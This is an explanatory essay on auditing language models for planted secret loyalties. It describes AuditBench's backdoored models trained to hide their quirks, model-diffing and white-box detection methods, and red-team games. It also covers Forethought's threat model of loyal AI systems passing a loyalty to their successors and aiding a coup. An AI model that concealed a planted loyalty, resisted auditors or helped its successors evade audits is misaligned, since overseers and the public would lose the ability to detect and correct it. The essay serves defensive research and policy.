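Researchers can't judge an audit method from one model, and the 2025 hidden-objective exercise had only one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours for *AuditBench*, including a secret loyalty to a state, and measured how often an AI agent could identify each model's behaviour with different tools. The agent could examine only the finished model. Other researchers have since used the same models to test how much more an auditor learns by comparing a suspect model with its version before fine-tuning.

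### The 56 models

AuditBench trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's open chat model, to play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company. Each version has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every answer, while others depend on the circumstances. The Secret Loyalty models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when they discuss policy. The Contextual Optimism models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, which makes them the closest match to a model that favours Corvane only with staff of the ministry that licenses mines.

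Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behaviour in reports about PRISM-4. All the models were then trained not to confess, in either a milder or a stricter form. They reported in March 2026 that before this step the transcript models confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts and the document models on about 51 per cent. After the stricter training, the rates were about 1 and 2 per cent.

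The models trained on transcripts are the better stand-in for a loyalty planted through fine-tuning data, because poisoned conversations would show the favouritism without having to describe it. The models trained on documents have the same weakness as the 2025 exercise, where the training data explicitly explained the hidden objective.

### How the agent investigates

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that Lamerton and Roger used to screen their data. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, and in most runs it has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses. Another AI model checks the guesses against the true behaviour, and one match counts as success. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

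Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient. An agent that always guessed flattery, self-promotion and deference to users would succeed on 12 of the 56 models, or 21 per cent, without investigating anything. There is also no penalty for wrong guesses, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. An agent could succeed by naming ten possible loyalties, nine of them false, which would be much less useful to a regulator than the success rates suggest.

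### Results by tool and by training method

The table gives the share of runs that succeeded across all 56 models.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or model-written user turns, operated by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Activation steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
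| Model-written user turns, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling, text completion and model-written user turns resemble the techniques that Lamerton and Roger tried on their Qwen models. These three methods made no difference when the agent used them by itself, but they helped a great deal when a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned every answer to the agent.

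The team's training method affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on document models with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2 per cent on transcript models with the stricter kind. Text completion with a helper reached 87 and 83 per cent on the two groups of document models. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A high score on document models is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a loyalty planted through sample conversations.

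The announcement lists Secret Loyalty and Contextual Optimism among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out, and the agent can't identify a bias it has never observed. The team also used some of the Secret Loyalty models to develop its tools, so success on them would probably overstate how well the tools work on an unfamiliar loyalty. On the other hand, the agent had no list of likely principals to check. An auditor going through Banerjee's high-priority principals would reach Russia quickly, and could ask the model for advice on a dispute involving Russia, then on the same dispute with the countries swapped.

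The results for Contextual Optimism are more encouraging. With chat alone the agent rarely found it, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the helper had the model write the user's side of the conversation, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model. The same technique might make a model loyal to Corvane write messages from ministry staff, which would give an auditor the activation condition without a tip-off. But the document and transcript models tested here had only the milder training against confession, and for transcript models the helper tools lost most of their advantage under the stricter kind.

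### What the white-box tools do

The agent could also use tools that read or change the model's activations:

- The sparse autoencoder's features come with readable labels. The tool runs the model on 50 general questions, takes the 50 strongest features at each token and discards those about grammar or formatting. It then keeps the places where the remaining features share a theme and gives the agent the list.
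- Activation steering changes the model while it writes. The team subtracted the activations for a deceptive answer from those for an honest one and added the difference at every token of a new conversation. The agent sees the steered answer beside the normal one. A second version uses the difference between replies that begin with an admission and ordinary replies.
- The logit lens treats activations from partway through the network as if they were the final ones, and shows which words the model would choose at that point. The team kept only the places where this early choice differed sharply from the final one.
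- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. The tool asks it five times about each token.

On document models with the milder training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On transcript models with the same training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with the stricter training, the average success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. These results are disappointing for white-box auditing, because the team had trained the models to resist questioning but not to hide the behaviour from tools that read activations.

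Individual tools sometimes made a large difference. One document model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling and in 15 with text completion with a helper, so the black-box tools were at least as good even in this case.

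### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

The team also tested each tool without the agent by running it on fixed prompts and having an AI model judge the output. Several tools that produced accurate clues in this test did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because the agent hardly used some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to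 faults they did not have.

Sometimes the agent had the right clue and drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. AuditBench concludes that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, while thinking of the right hypothesis is hard. This should be somewhat less of a problem for loyalties, because a list of principals supplies many of the hypotheses in advance. A feature about mining would mean little to an agent looking for anything odd, but an agent checking for loyalty to Corvane would see that it was relevant. The agent in AuditBench was also a small model, and according to the paper, the gap may narrow as agents improve.

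### Subtracting the old weights

Some AuditBench models had unintentionally learned to continue past their own answer and invent the user's reply, which a scan found in 20.3 per cent of sampled transcripts. The researchers traced this to the stricter training against confession, where an average of 11.2 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. They then compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama to look for other side effects, and found that the retrained models sometimes made up facts about PRISM-4 or went off topic.

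Comparing a model with its version from before fine-tuning is called model diffing. The version from before the suspect fine-tuning gives an auditor the matched control that black-box audits usually lack. Anything both versions do, such as helping almost any extremist who asks, cannot have come from the fine-tuning.

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a write-up on an AI safety forum, describes a direct way to do this. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix, the researchers subtracted the old weights from the new ones and split the difference into simple parts, ordered by strength:

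W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …

Each part changes how the matrix responds along one direction, and σ measures the size of that change. In the AuditBench models, the first part was usually much larger than the rest. The researchers guessed that it held the planted behaviour and that the smaller parts held the training not to confess it, so they added only the first part back to the original model. They asked the resulting model 15 questions inviting it to describe its quirks, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers.

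The method succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of attempts with document models, but on only 18 to 38 per cent with transcript models, about the same as chat alone. The researchers think this is because the method can at best undo the model's training to conceal its behaviour. Even before that training, transcript models seldom described their behaviour, probably because they had learnt it without reading a description of it. The method also did poorly on behaviours that depend on context, as a narrow loyalty does.

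*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same pattern and adds a black-box method, adversarial decoding. A language model scores every possible next word before choosing one. Adversarial decoding compares the suspect model's scores with those of a reference model and amplifies the differences. If fine-tuning had raised the chance of the word "Corvane" from one in a million to one in a thousand, ordinary sampling would seldom produce the word, but the comparison would reveal the change. The method matched the results of subtracting the weights. It also worked without the earlier model, using a reference model prompted to behave safely. That would matter for outside auditors, though they would still need the scores, which a chat window doesn't show.

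Both methods were tested under favourable conditions. Every AuditBench model has a single planted behaviour, and the team trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact set of changes to them. When the forum researchers tried their method on a version of the hidden-objective model, which had learnt 52 quirks, the strongest part of the difference revealed none of them. With the three strongest parts, GPT-5 identified three quirks and raised the possibility that reward models were involved.

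*Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* uses the same subtraction to monitor a model in use, checking whether its activations line up with the strongest directions of change in the weights. The paper reports nearly perfect detection of backdoor use. Like the probes on sleeper agents, this method gives a warning only when the trigger appears.

### Traces of the training subject

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that an auditor may not need to elicit the planted behaviour. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of random web text, recorded the activations for the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the two versions. They translated this average into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions,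 which pushed the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke.

The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions. It recognised the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of 33 test models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the results did so in 39 per cent. The agent with the results got enough of the details right to earn one of the top two grades for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

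One of the 33 models was fine-tuned only on number sequences written by a model with a preference for cats, and it acquired the same preference. Its activation differences clearly pointed to cats, though a person reading the training data would have seen only numbers. One of the main objections to data screening is Kwon's concern that a loyalty might pass through data that never mentions the principal. This result suggests that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning could catch what screening misses. However, it is a single example with an obvious preference, and a loyalty to Corvane that appeared only with officials might leave a fainter trace.

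*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. The paper tests this on hidden behaviours and newly learnt facts, and calls both tests proofs of concept.

### The Evil Twin study

An auditor with access to both models can still find nothing. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of a game in which a red team trained two similar models, one with a hidden flaw, and a blue team tried to identify the flawed model and its flaw. The red team could also release hints.

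The fifth round is the closest to a commercial loyalty. The red team fine-tuned a Gemma model with a billion weights to promote the detergent brand Tide when users asked about laundry. The blue team compared the models' internals in several ways, including with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together so that an auditor can look for features that only one of them has. The crosscoder's features were too noisy to interpret, and most of the other internal comparisons were also inconclusive. However, an analysis of the models' attention showed that emojis in a prompt triggered promotions of Tide. After receiving hints, the blue team also found the flaw by talking to the models about relevant subjects, during which one model invented companies with Tide in their names.

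The other language rounds went much the same way. In a round on false medical advice, the blue team noticed that one model had extra LoRA components, which accidentally revealed that it was the flawed model but not what it did. In another, the team needed a strong hint to discover that a model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The comparisons worked better on small image classifiers, where one method picked the flawed model in 82 per cent of cases without the more specific hints and in every case with them. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, an abstract of the same study on the ICML conference's website, also concludes that effective audits of language models need some hint about the flaw.

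The study's time and computing were limited, so a better-funded team might have done more with the same access. But *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* describes a similar difficulty with automated auditors. When the change was subtle, agents that compared two models did better than agents that examined only one. But when these agents compared a model trained to have a secret behaviour with the original, they found real differences and missed the intended one. The researchers attribute the failure to the test model. The result also shows that fine-tuning changes many things at once, and an auditor has to work out which changes were intended.

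### A loyalty inside a large ordinary run

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose fine-tuning served mainly to plant something. Minder and colleagues think this is why the traces were so easy to read. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training errors by always favouring baking, even on text about something else. When the team removed this constant bias, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models it tested did better on ordinary text.

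When the team mixed the planted documents with an equal amount of unrelated web text, the agents on average no longer got further than recognising the general subject. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations, as is done to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace. The researchers conclude that most test models are unrealistically easy to audit this way.

In the Corvane example, 3,000 of the 100,000 conversations, or 3 per cent, carry the loyalty, compared with half in the experiment where the agents began to fail. Most of the difference between the two versions would come from the other 97,000 conversations, which teach the model ordinary things such as writing better emails and refusing dangerous requests. The strongest part of the weight difference would probably reflect these ordinary changes too. Lamerton and Roger's results with diluted Qwen models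 suggest that a model could still learn such a loyalty, and the extra drift in those models would make it harder to find.

A loyalty added as a separate last step should be much easier to find. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared the finished model with the original pretrained one, so the difference included all the ordinary training that had made it an assistant as well as the training on planted documents. The agent did about as well as before, because the narrow training at the end dominated everything earlier. Banerjee worries that an attacker would insert a loyalty late to spare it from later training, but this looks somewhat less serious if auditors can obtain an earlier checkpoint.

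When a loyalty is mixed into ordinary data, an auditor would do better to test a specific suspicion than to look for whatever stands out. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's weights towards a suspected behaviour. This brought the behaviour out more strongly in models that already had a hidden tendency to it, and separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. The difference between suspect and clean models shrank when the researchers trained too many of the weights. An auditor would have to repeat the test for each candidate principal and secure the copies, since each would have been deliberately trained towards a loyalty.

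### What an outside auditor would need

The simplest comparison doesn't require access to the weights. An auditor could pose as ministry staff, ask the model the same mining questions before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the newer version favors Corvane more. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a black-box comparison by a language model did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences in more general terms.

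| Access to the earlier and later versions | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Chat | Ask both the same questions and compare the answers |
| Scores for every possible next word | Look for words that fine-tuning made more likely but that rarely appear |
| Weights | Subtract one version from the other, compare activations, or train both towards a suspected loyalty |
| A series of dated checkpoints | Find when the loyalty appeared, and so which data to read |

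Computing power is a modest obstacle. Both versions of a model with 405 billion weights would fit on one large disk, and subtracting one set of weights from the other does not require running the model. Comparing activations does require running it, which takes a server with many GPUs for the largest models, but processing 10,000 short texts takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

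The comparison needs a checkpoint saved before the poisoning. If the loyalty entered during pretraining, or came from an older model's data, both versions would have it and the comparison would not reveal it. For conversations, a checkpoint from after the basic assistant training is a better control than a purely pretrained model. A chief executive behind the plot could hand over a checkpoint that already had the loyalty. Auditors could guard against this if the company had published a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, though the hash would prove only that nobody had swapped the file later.

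Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning could help an auditor find the training data that planted a loyalty. Suppose someone slipped a batch of poisoned examples into a fine-tuning run of a million conversations, and the company saved 1,000 checkpoints. An auditor with a reliable test for the loyalty would start with the middle checkpoint, then test the middle of whichever half contained the change, and keep halving the range. Ten tests would narrow the search to about 1,000 conversations. Reading those at three minutes each would take 50 hours, compared with 50,000 for the whole set. The search would work less well if the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run, because the loyalty would grow gradually.

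Companies that fine-tune somebody else's open model can already do all of this, since they have the version they started from. For models that a company develops itself and keeps private, outsiders depend on disclosure, and on the EU's form companies are asked only to name any base model. There are good reasons not to publish the earlier checkpoints of the most capable models, since a version without safety training may help with dangerous requests and competitors could learn from it. These are weak objections to letting approved auditors test the checkpoints on the company's own machines. Companies save many of these files anyway, so they would mainly need to keep them for longer and supervise the visits.

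## Audits proposed against AI-enabled coups

Auditors can test a company's old checkpoints only if someone has the power to make the company give them access. One argument for granting that power is that secretly loyal AI could help overthrow a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which claims that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

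### How a loyalty could spread from a company to an army

Coup leaders have always needed other people. Soldiers have to obey them, officials have to go on working for them, and both can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this check to weaken once AI systems outperform top human experts and can replace those people. A head of state might then demand systems that openly obey him, or a few people might keep the most powerful hacking and planning abilities to themselves. Secret loyalties would work less visibly, and the authors think they would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company. They describe a route with several steps:

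1. AI systems replace the company's researchers and take orders from the chief executive.
2. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
4. The armed forces buy systems that these models run or helped to design.
5. The systems behave normally until he orders them to act.

Tests at the fourth step may come too late, because models that are already loyal could work hard to help their successors pass. The whole army would not have to use the systems either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

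The argument is about systems far more capable than those of 2025. The authors thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent 2025 model without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. The second reason looks weaker now that Lamerton and Roger have built small models with a narrow loyalty that black-box audits mostly missed, although the researchers did not have to hide their work from colleagues.

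*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they examine, or that the best detection methods may need access to training data and model internals that companies don't give them. It does not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one, and it expects detection to improve too. If the warning is right, the outcome depends heavily on what auditors are allowed to see, which companies and governments can decide now.

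### The audits and security measures in the coup report

Forethought asks companies to commission alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. It says auditors should get comprehensive access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code, the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to that code, and other relevant logs. Forethought reasons that planting a sophisticated loyalty may take unusual techniques that are easier to recognise in code and data than in the finished model. In the Corvane case, the data would contain the 3,000 conversations, and the change history might show who added the script that produced them.

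Audits are meant to detect a secret loyalty after somebody has planted it. The report also proposes measures to make planting one harder, each of which would stop some attackers but not others.

| Measure | What it would make harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give each stage of development to a different team | One person shaping the model from specification to training | An executive who manages all the teams |
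| Have several people review all development code | A lone engineer adding something unnoticed | Reviewers who conspire, as the report notes |
| Apply access controls to senior executives too | Leaders using their rank to reach the data or weights | A leader who can abolish the controls |
| Save a hash of the finished weights in several safe places and check it regularly | Someone altering the model after training | A loyalty that the model already had |
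| Log and restrict the use of models without safeguards | Insiders getting an AI system to do the work | Staff who remove safeguards by further fine-tuning |
| Train AI systems to refuse to help with secret loyalties | A chief executive using an automated workforce | Systems that are already loyal to him |

The company should then have a team try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions, to find out whether the measures work together. This would test the reviewers and security staff as well as the auditors, which no published blind audit has done.

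The report says governments should require these measures through purchasing contracts, regulation and legislation. It also recommends that they build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and develop military AI with systems from several independent companies. Using several contractors would offer little protection if they all relied on the same AI company's models.

These measures would slow companies down, and a court could demand the logs as evidence against them. A more serious objection is that anyone powerful enough to stage a coup could remove the safeguards first. The authors reply that a government can't change its supplier's terms of service alone, and that other powerful people would resist losing their say in decisions. They also think many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. That seems plausible for an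 executive, but much less so for a foreign intelligence service that can plan for years.

### Davidson's Plans A, B and C

In his January 2026 research agenda for Forethought, Davidson sorts the possible defences into three situations according to how well a company protects its models and data.

| | Prevents anyone swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Audits the trained model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
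|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Davidson suspects that leading AI companies are in Plan C, where an audit is of limited use because somebody could replace the approved model with one that no auditor has examined. Better detection methods can't solve this, so he treats it as a matter of ordinary security and would give it only about 5 per cent of new research effort. He suggests that demonstrating what a secretly loyal model could do might put pressure on companies to improve.

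Under Plan B the audited model is the one that people use, but an attacker might still have added data that nobody recorded. Auditors then have to work from the model alone, perhaps searching for a loyalty that appears only after a password they don't know. Davidson expects this to be insufficient in the end, though he offers this as a judgement, not an experimental result. He thinks the attacker's position is much stronger than under Plan A and that defenders would probably need extra advantages. For example, they might have far more computing power and train the model last, or they might limit the harm a secretly loyal model can do in use without detecting the loyalty.

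The published audits partly support him. The AuditBench agent had no training data, like a Plan B auditor, and it usually failed on the hardest models. However, the agent was a small model and had no earlier version of the suspect model to compare with. The 2025 hidden-objective exercise has limited relevance because no team had to work with the weights but without the training data.

Dated checkpoints could make Plan B considerably stronger, since an auditor could find out when a loyalty appeared. But a company that stored every checkpoint where nobody could alter it would already have built much of what Plan A requires, so it might as well record the data too.

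In Plan A, the company can filter the data before training, or save it for auditors to search afterwards. Davidson expects the defender to have a strong advantage here, but that depends on somebody recognising the poisoned examples. A complete, tamper-proof record of 100,000 conversations would include the 3,000 about Corvane, but reviewers might still find nothing wrong with them.

Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because highly capable AI systems could do much of the engineering. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects Plan B instead. He would therefore give about 55 per cent of new research effort to Plan B and 40 per cent to Plan A. But an AI system that helps build the records might already have a secret loyalty to protect, so companies would do better to start keeping them while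 people can still check the work.

### What Kwon and colleagues recommend

Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that defenders need technical solutions because governance and public scrutiny can't deal with loyalties designed to escape them. Yet much of their advice to companies and governments is organisational. They want developers to treat the training pipeline as a security problem and apply "zero trust" to it, which means that the system checks each request and nobody gets access because of rank or past approval. A chief executive who wanted to add a batch of conversations to the training data would need the same approvals as a junior engineer.

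Companies should also include tests for particular principals in their internal safety audits. Auditors would routinely put commercial models in situations where each principal's interests are at stake and make the kind of matched comparison that Lamerton and Roger used. Narrow loyalties would still be hard to catch this way.

Kwon and colleagues advise governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get the tools for evaluating a model from someone other than its supplier. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's conversations for harmful content. An insider who could poison a chatbot's data might therefore be able to compromise the classifier as well. Independent tools would avoid this, but they might be worse, since the company that built a model usually understands it best. A government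 could use both the supplier's tools and independent ones, and investigate when their results differed.

### Banerjee's case that defenders have the advantage

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment because a person has to plant them. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research and then instruct one to plant the loyalty. Those instructions would have to be specific and close to ordinary language, so a company could look for them in its logs of staff requests to AI systems. Reading them would be much easier than following the reasoning of a superhuman AI.

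Monitoring instructions would help only if attackers use an AI researcher. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty with ordinary fine-tuning. A chief executive who orders conversations from a contractor may never type a suspicious request, and a foreign service could do its preparation on its own machines. Someone must also read the logs, and that person may work for the suspect. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it would catch careless insiders at little cost, but a clean log doesn't rule out planted data from outside the company.

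Banerjee's second claim is that competing companies' models are unlikely to share the same loyalty, so they can check one another. Suppose that any one model has a 2 per cent chance of being loyal to Corvane, and that a ministry uses models from three companies. If the chances were independent, all three would be loyal in only 8 cases in a million. But if the whole risk came from a data firm that sold the same batch to all three companies, the chance that all three were loyal would be 2 per cent. Three loyal models would agree with one another about Corvane, and the ministry would take their agreement as reassurance. Companies also train models on the output of other models, which could spread a preference without a common supplier. The weakest part of the argument is Banerjee's assumption that an attacker would have to get into each company separately. Cross-checking would be more reliable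 if governments knew which suppliers the companies shared.

A third advantage is that defenders need to catch each culprit only once. A company can dismiss an employee who planted a loyalty, prosecutors can charge him, and other AI companies can refuse to hire him. Accidental misalignment has no culprit, so it may return in the next training run. Banerjee acknowledges that catching culprits works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute and can send someone else.

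The stronger objection is that investigators may be unable to identify the culprit. A model's favouritism shows who would benefit from the loyalty, but only the company's records can show who planted it, and the two people may never have met. If investigators blamed the wrong employee, the search would end with the culprit still at the company. The threat of punishment would also matter less to someone who expected to control the courts if the plan succeeded. Even if investigators identified the right person, the company would still have to find every dataset and model that person had worked on.

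Banerjee also suggests, more tentatively, that defenders with as much skill and computing power as an attacker could try any method the attacker uses and learn what traces it leaves. The attacker will probably want to confirm that the loyalty works, so some test for it must exist. However, that test may depend on a condition known only to the attacker, and Banerjee says only that a matching detection method is possible. Banerjee is also not confident that the leading companies have the monitoring and security that these advantages depend on.

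### Who should audit when the suspect runs the company

Forethought prefers independent outside auditors. If a company refuses to give them full access, Forethought proposes that an internal team audit with deep access while outsiders audit with less. This is a reasonable compromise when the suspect is an engineer or a supplier, because the company wants to know the truth. It fails in the report's main concern, a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, because the internal team would have to report what it found to the chief executive or go around him.

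An outside firm has a similar problem if the chief executive chooses it, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract. He could also decide which files it sees. Bringing in the government solves that problem but creates another when the suspect is a head of government.

| Suspect | Auditors with a conflict of interest | Auditors in a better position |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer or data supplier | The suspect's own team or firm | The company's security staff, with outside help |
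| Chief executive | Staff he can dismiss, or a firm he hires | A firm that a regulator appoints and that reports to the regulator |
| Head of government | Agencies that answer to him | Auditors who report to the legislature, including the opposition |

Nobody knows at the start which row applies, so auditors would be safest sending their findings to more than one body. The coup report similarly proposes sharing information about AI projects in general with a significant number of employees, officials, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes. A board of directors that is truly independent of the chief executive could also receive an audit report, although it would usually depend on the chief executive's staff to explain it.

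The report also recommends giving auditors access to the company's best AI systems for AI research, so that they are skilled enough to recognise sophisticated tampering. This conflicts with Kwon and colleagues' advice on independent tools, because the company's system might be loyal to the person under investigation. One way round this would be to let that system suggest places to look while people and other companies' models check what it finds. If it found no tampering, that would be only weak evidence that there was none.

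### Who should see the data and the methods

Publishing the training data would let anyone search it, but private fine-tuning data is poorly suited to publication because it may contain users' conversations, trade secrets and examples of dangerous requests. Regulators can receive the data in confidence, and the EU's AI Office can already demand documents. However, few regulators have staff who could search millions of conversations for subtle favouritism. Vetted auditors working on the company's own machines seem the best option for searching the data. The regulator would decide who qualifies and receive the full report.

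Davidson warns in his agenda for Forethought that an attacker who can practise against the defenders' audit methods may have a very strong advantage, in which case companies should restrict who knows the details. Some evidence supports this. For example, the test that reads triggers from a model's weights failed on every backdoor whose makers had adapted to it. To measure the advantage, Davidson proposes experiments in which researchers keep the defenders' methods constant while a second team tries to defeat them with gradually more knowledge and access, then improve the methods in response.

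Keeping an audit method secret also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in it, and a company could call a weak audit rigorous. Secrecy within the company doesn't help if the suspect is an executive who can ask for the details, so it would make more sense for outside auditors to keep them from the company's leadership.

Auditors could publish the kinds of test they use, how often these detect planted loyalties and how often they wrongly flag models that have none. They would withhold the questions, the list of principals and conditions, and the dates of the tests. They could publish a hash of the test set before the audit to show later that they had not changed the tests to suit the result. A similar split between published and withheld information could apply to test models with planted loyalties. A researcher on Kwon's paper has suggested building such models and publishing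 what researchers learn from them, without describing how they were made.

Davidson's point also affects how much auditors should tell a company after an audit. Explaining exactly which conversations revealed a loyalty would help an honest developer look for the cause, but it would also show a dishonest one what to correct. Auditors could reduce that risk by giving the details to the regulator first, and to the company once someone has secured copies of the data and logs.

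### Whether the new audit rules reach training data

Illinois is the first American state to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's law requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

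The heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that each must publish a safety framework and, from 1 January 2028, have an outside auditor check whether it follows that framework. The public gets a redacted summary, and the full audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so the chief executive would not be the only person to read it.

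This arrangement is clearer about who receives the findings than about what auditors look for. An auditor who checks compliance starts from what the developer has promised. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. A promise to control who can add fine-tuning data would fit under internal governance, and auditors could then ask for the approval records. Without such a promise in the framework, an auditor could find full compliance in a company whose latest model favoured Corvane. The summary also mentions rules on auditors' access, but it does not list training data among the subjects.

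The law is also about catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could cause large-scale harm. WTOP News gives the examples of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. A loyalty built for a violent coup might qualify, but one that helped a firm win mining licences almost certainly would not. A developer could therefore have a good framework for catastrophic risk without ever testing its models for favouritism.

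CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes the trade group TechNet, which objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet has a point about secret loyalties, because no one has established how often any audit method misses them or reports them falsely. An accounting firm could still check who approved a batch of data, much as it checks who approved a payment, while specialists search the model.

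Two other parts of the law may do more than the audits to counter a secret loyalty planted by a company's leaders. From 2028, large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and the law forbids retaliation against people who use it. From 2027, the law also forbids material misrepresentation about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A developer that promised to control its training data but secretly let the chief executive ignore the controls could therefore break the law even if nobody detected the loyalty. The maximum penalty is 3 million dollars per violation, according to CBS News. That is 0.6 per cent of the revenue at which the law's main duties begin, and it is unlikely to deter someone hoping to take over a government.

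Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally binding, so a company can stop cooperating when an auditor asks for something awkward.

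Embedded evaluators could be the more useful of the two against a planted loyalty, because they might notice an unusual order or a skipped approval as it happened. To do that, they would need permission to read the fine-tuning data and the records of who changed it, and someone outside the company they could alert if a manager withdrew that permission.
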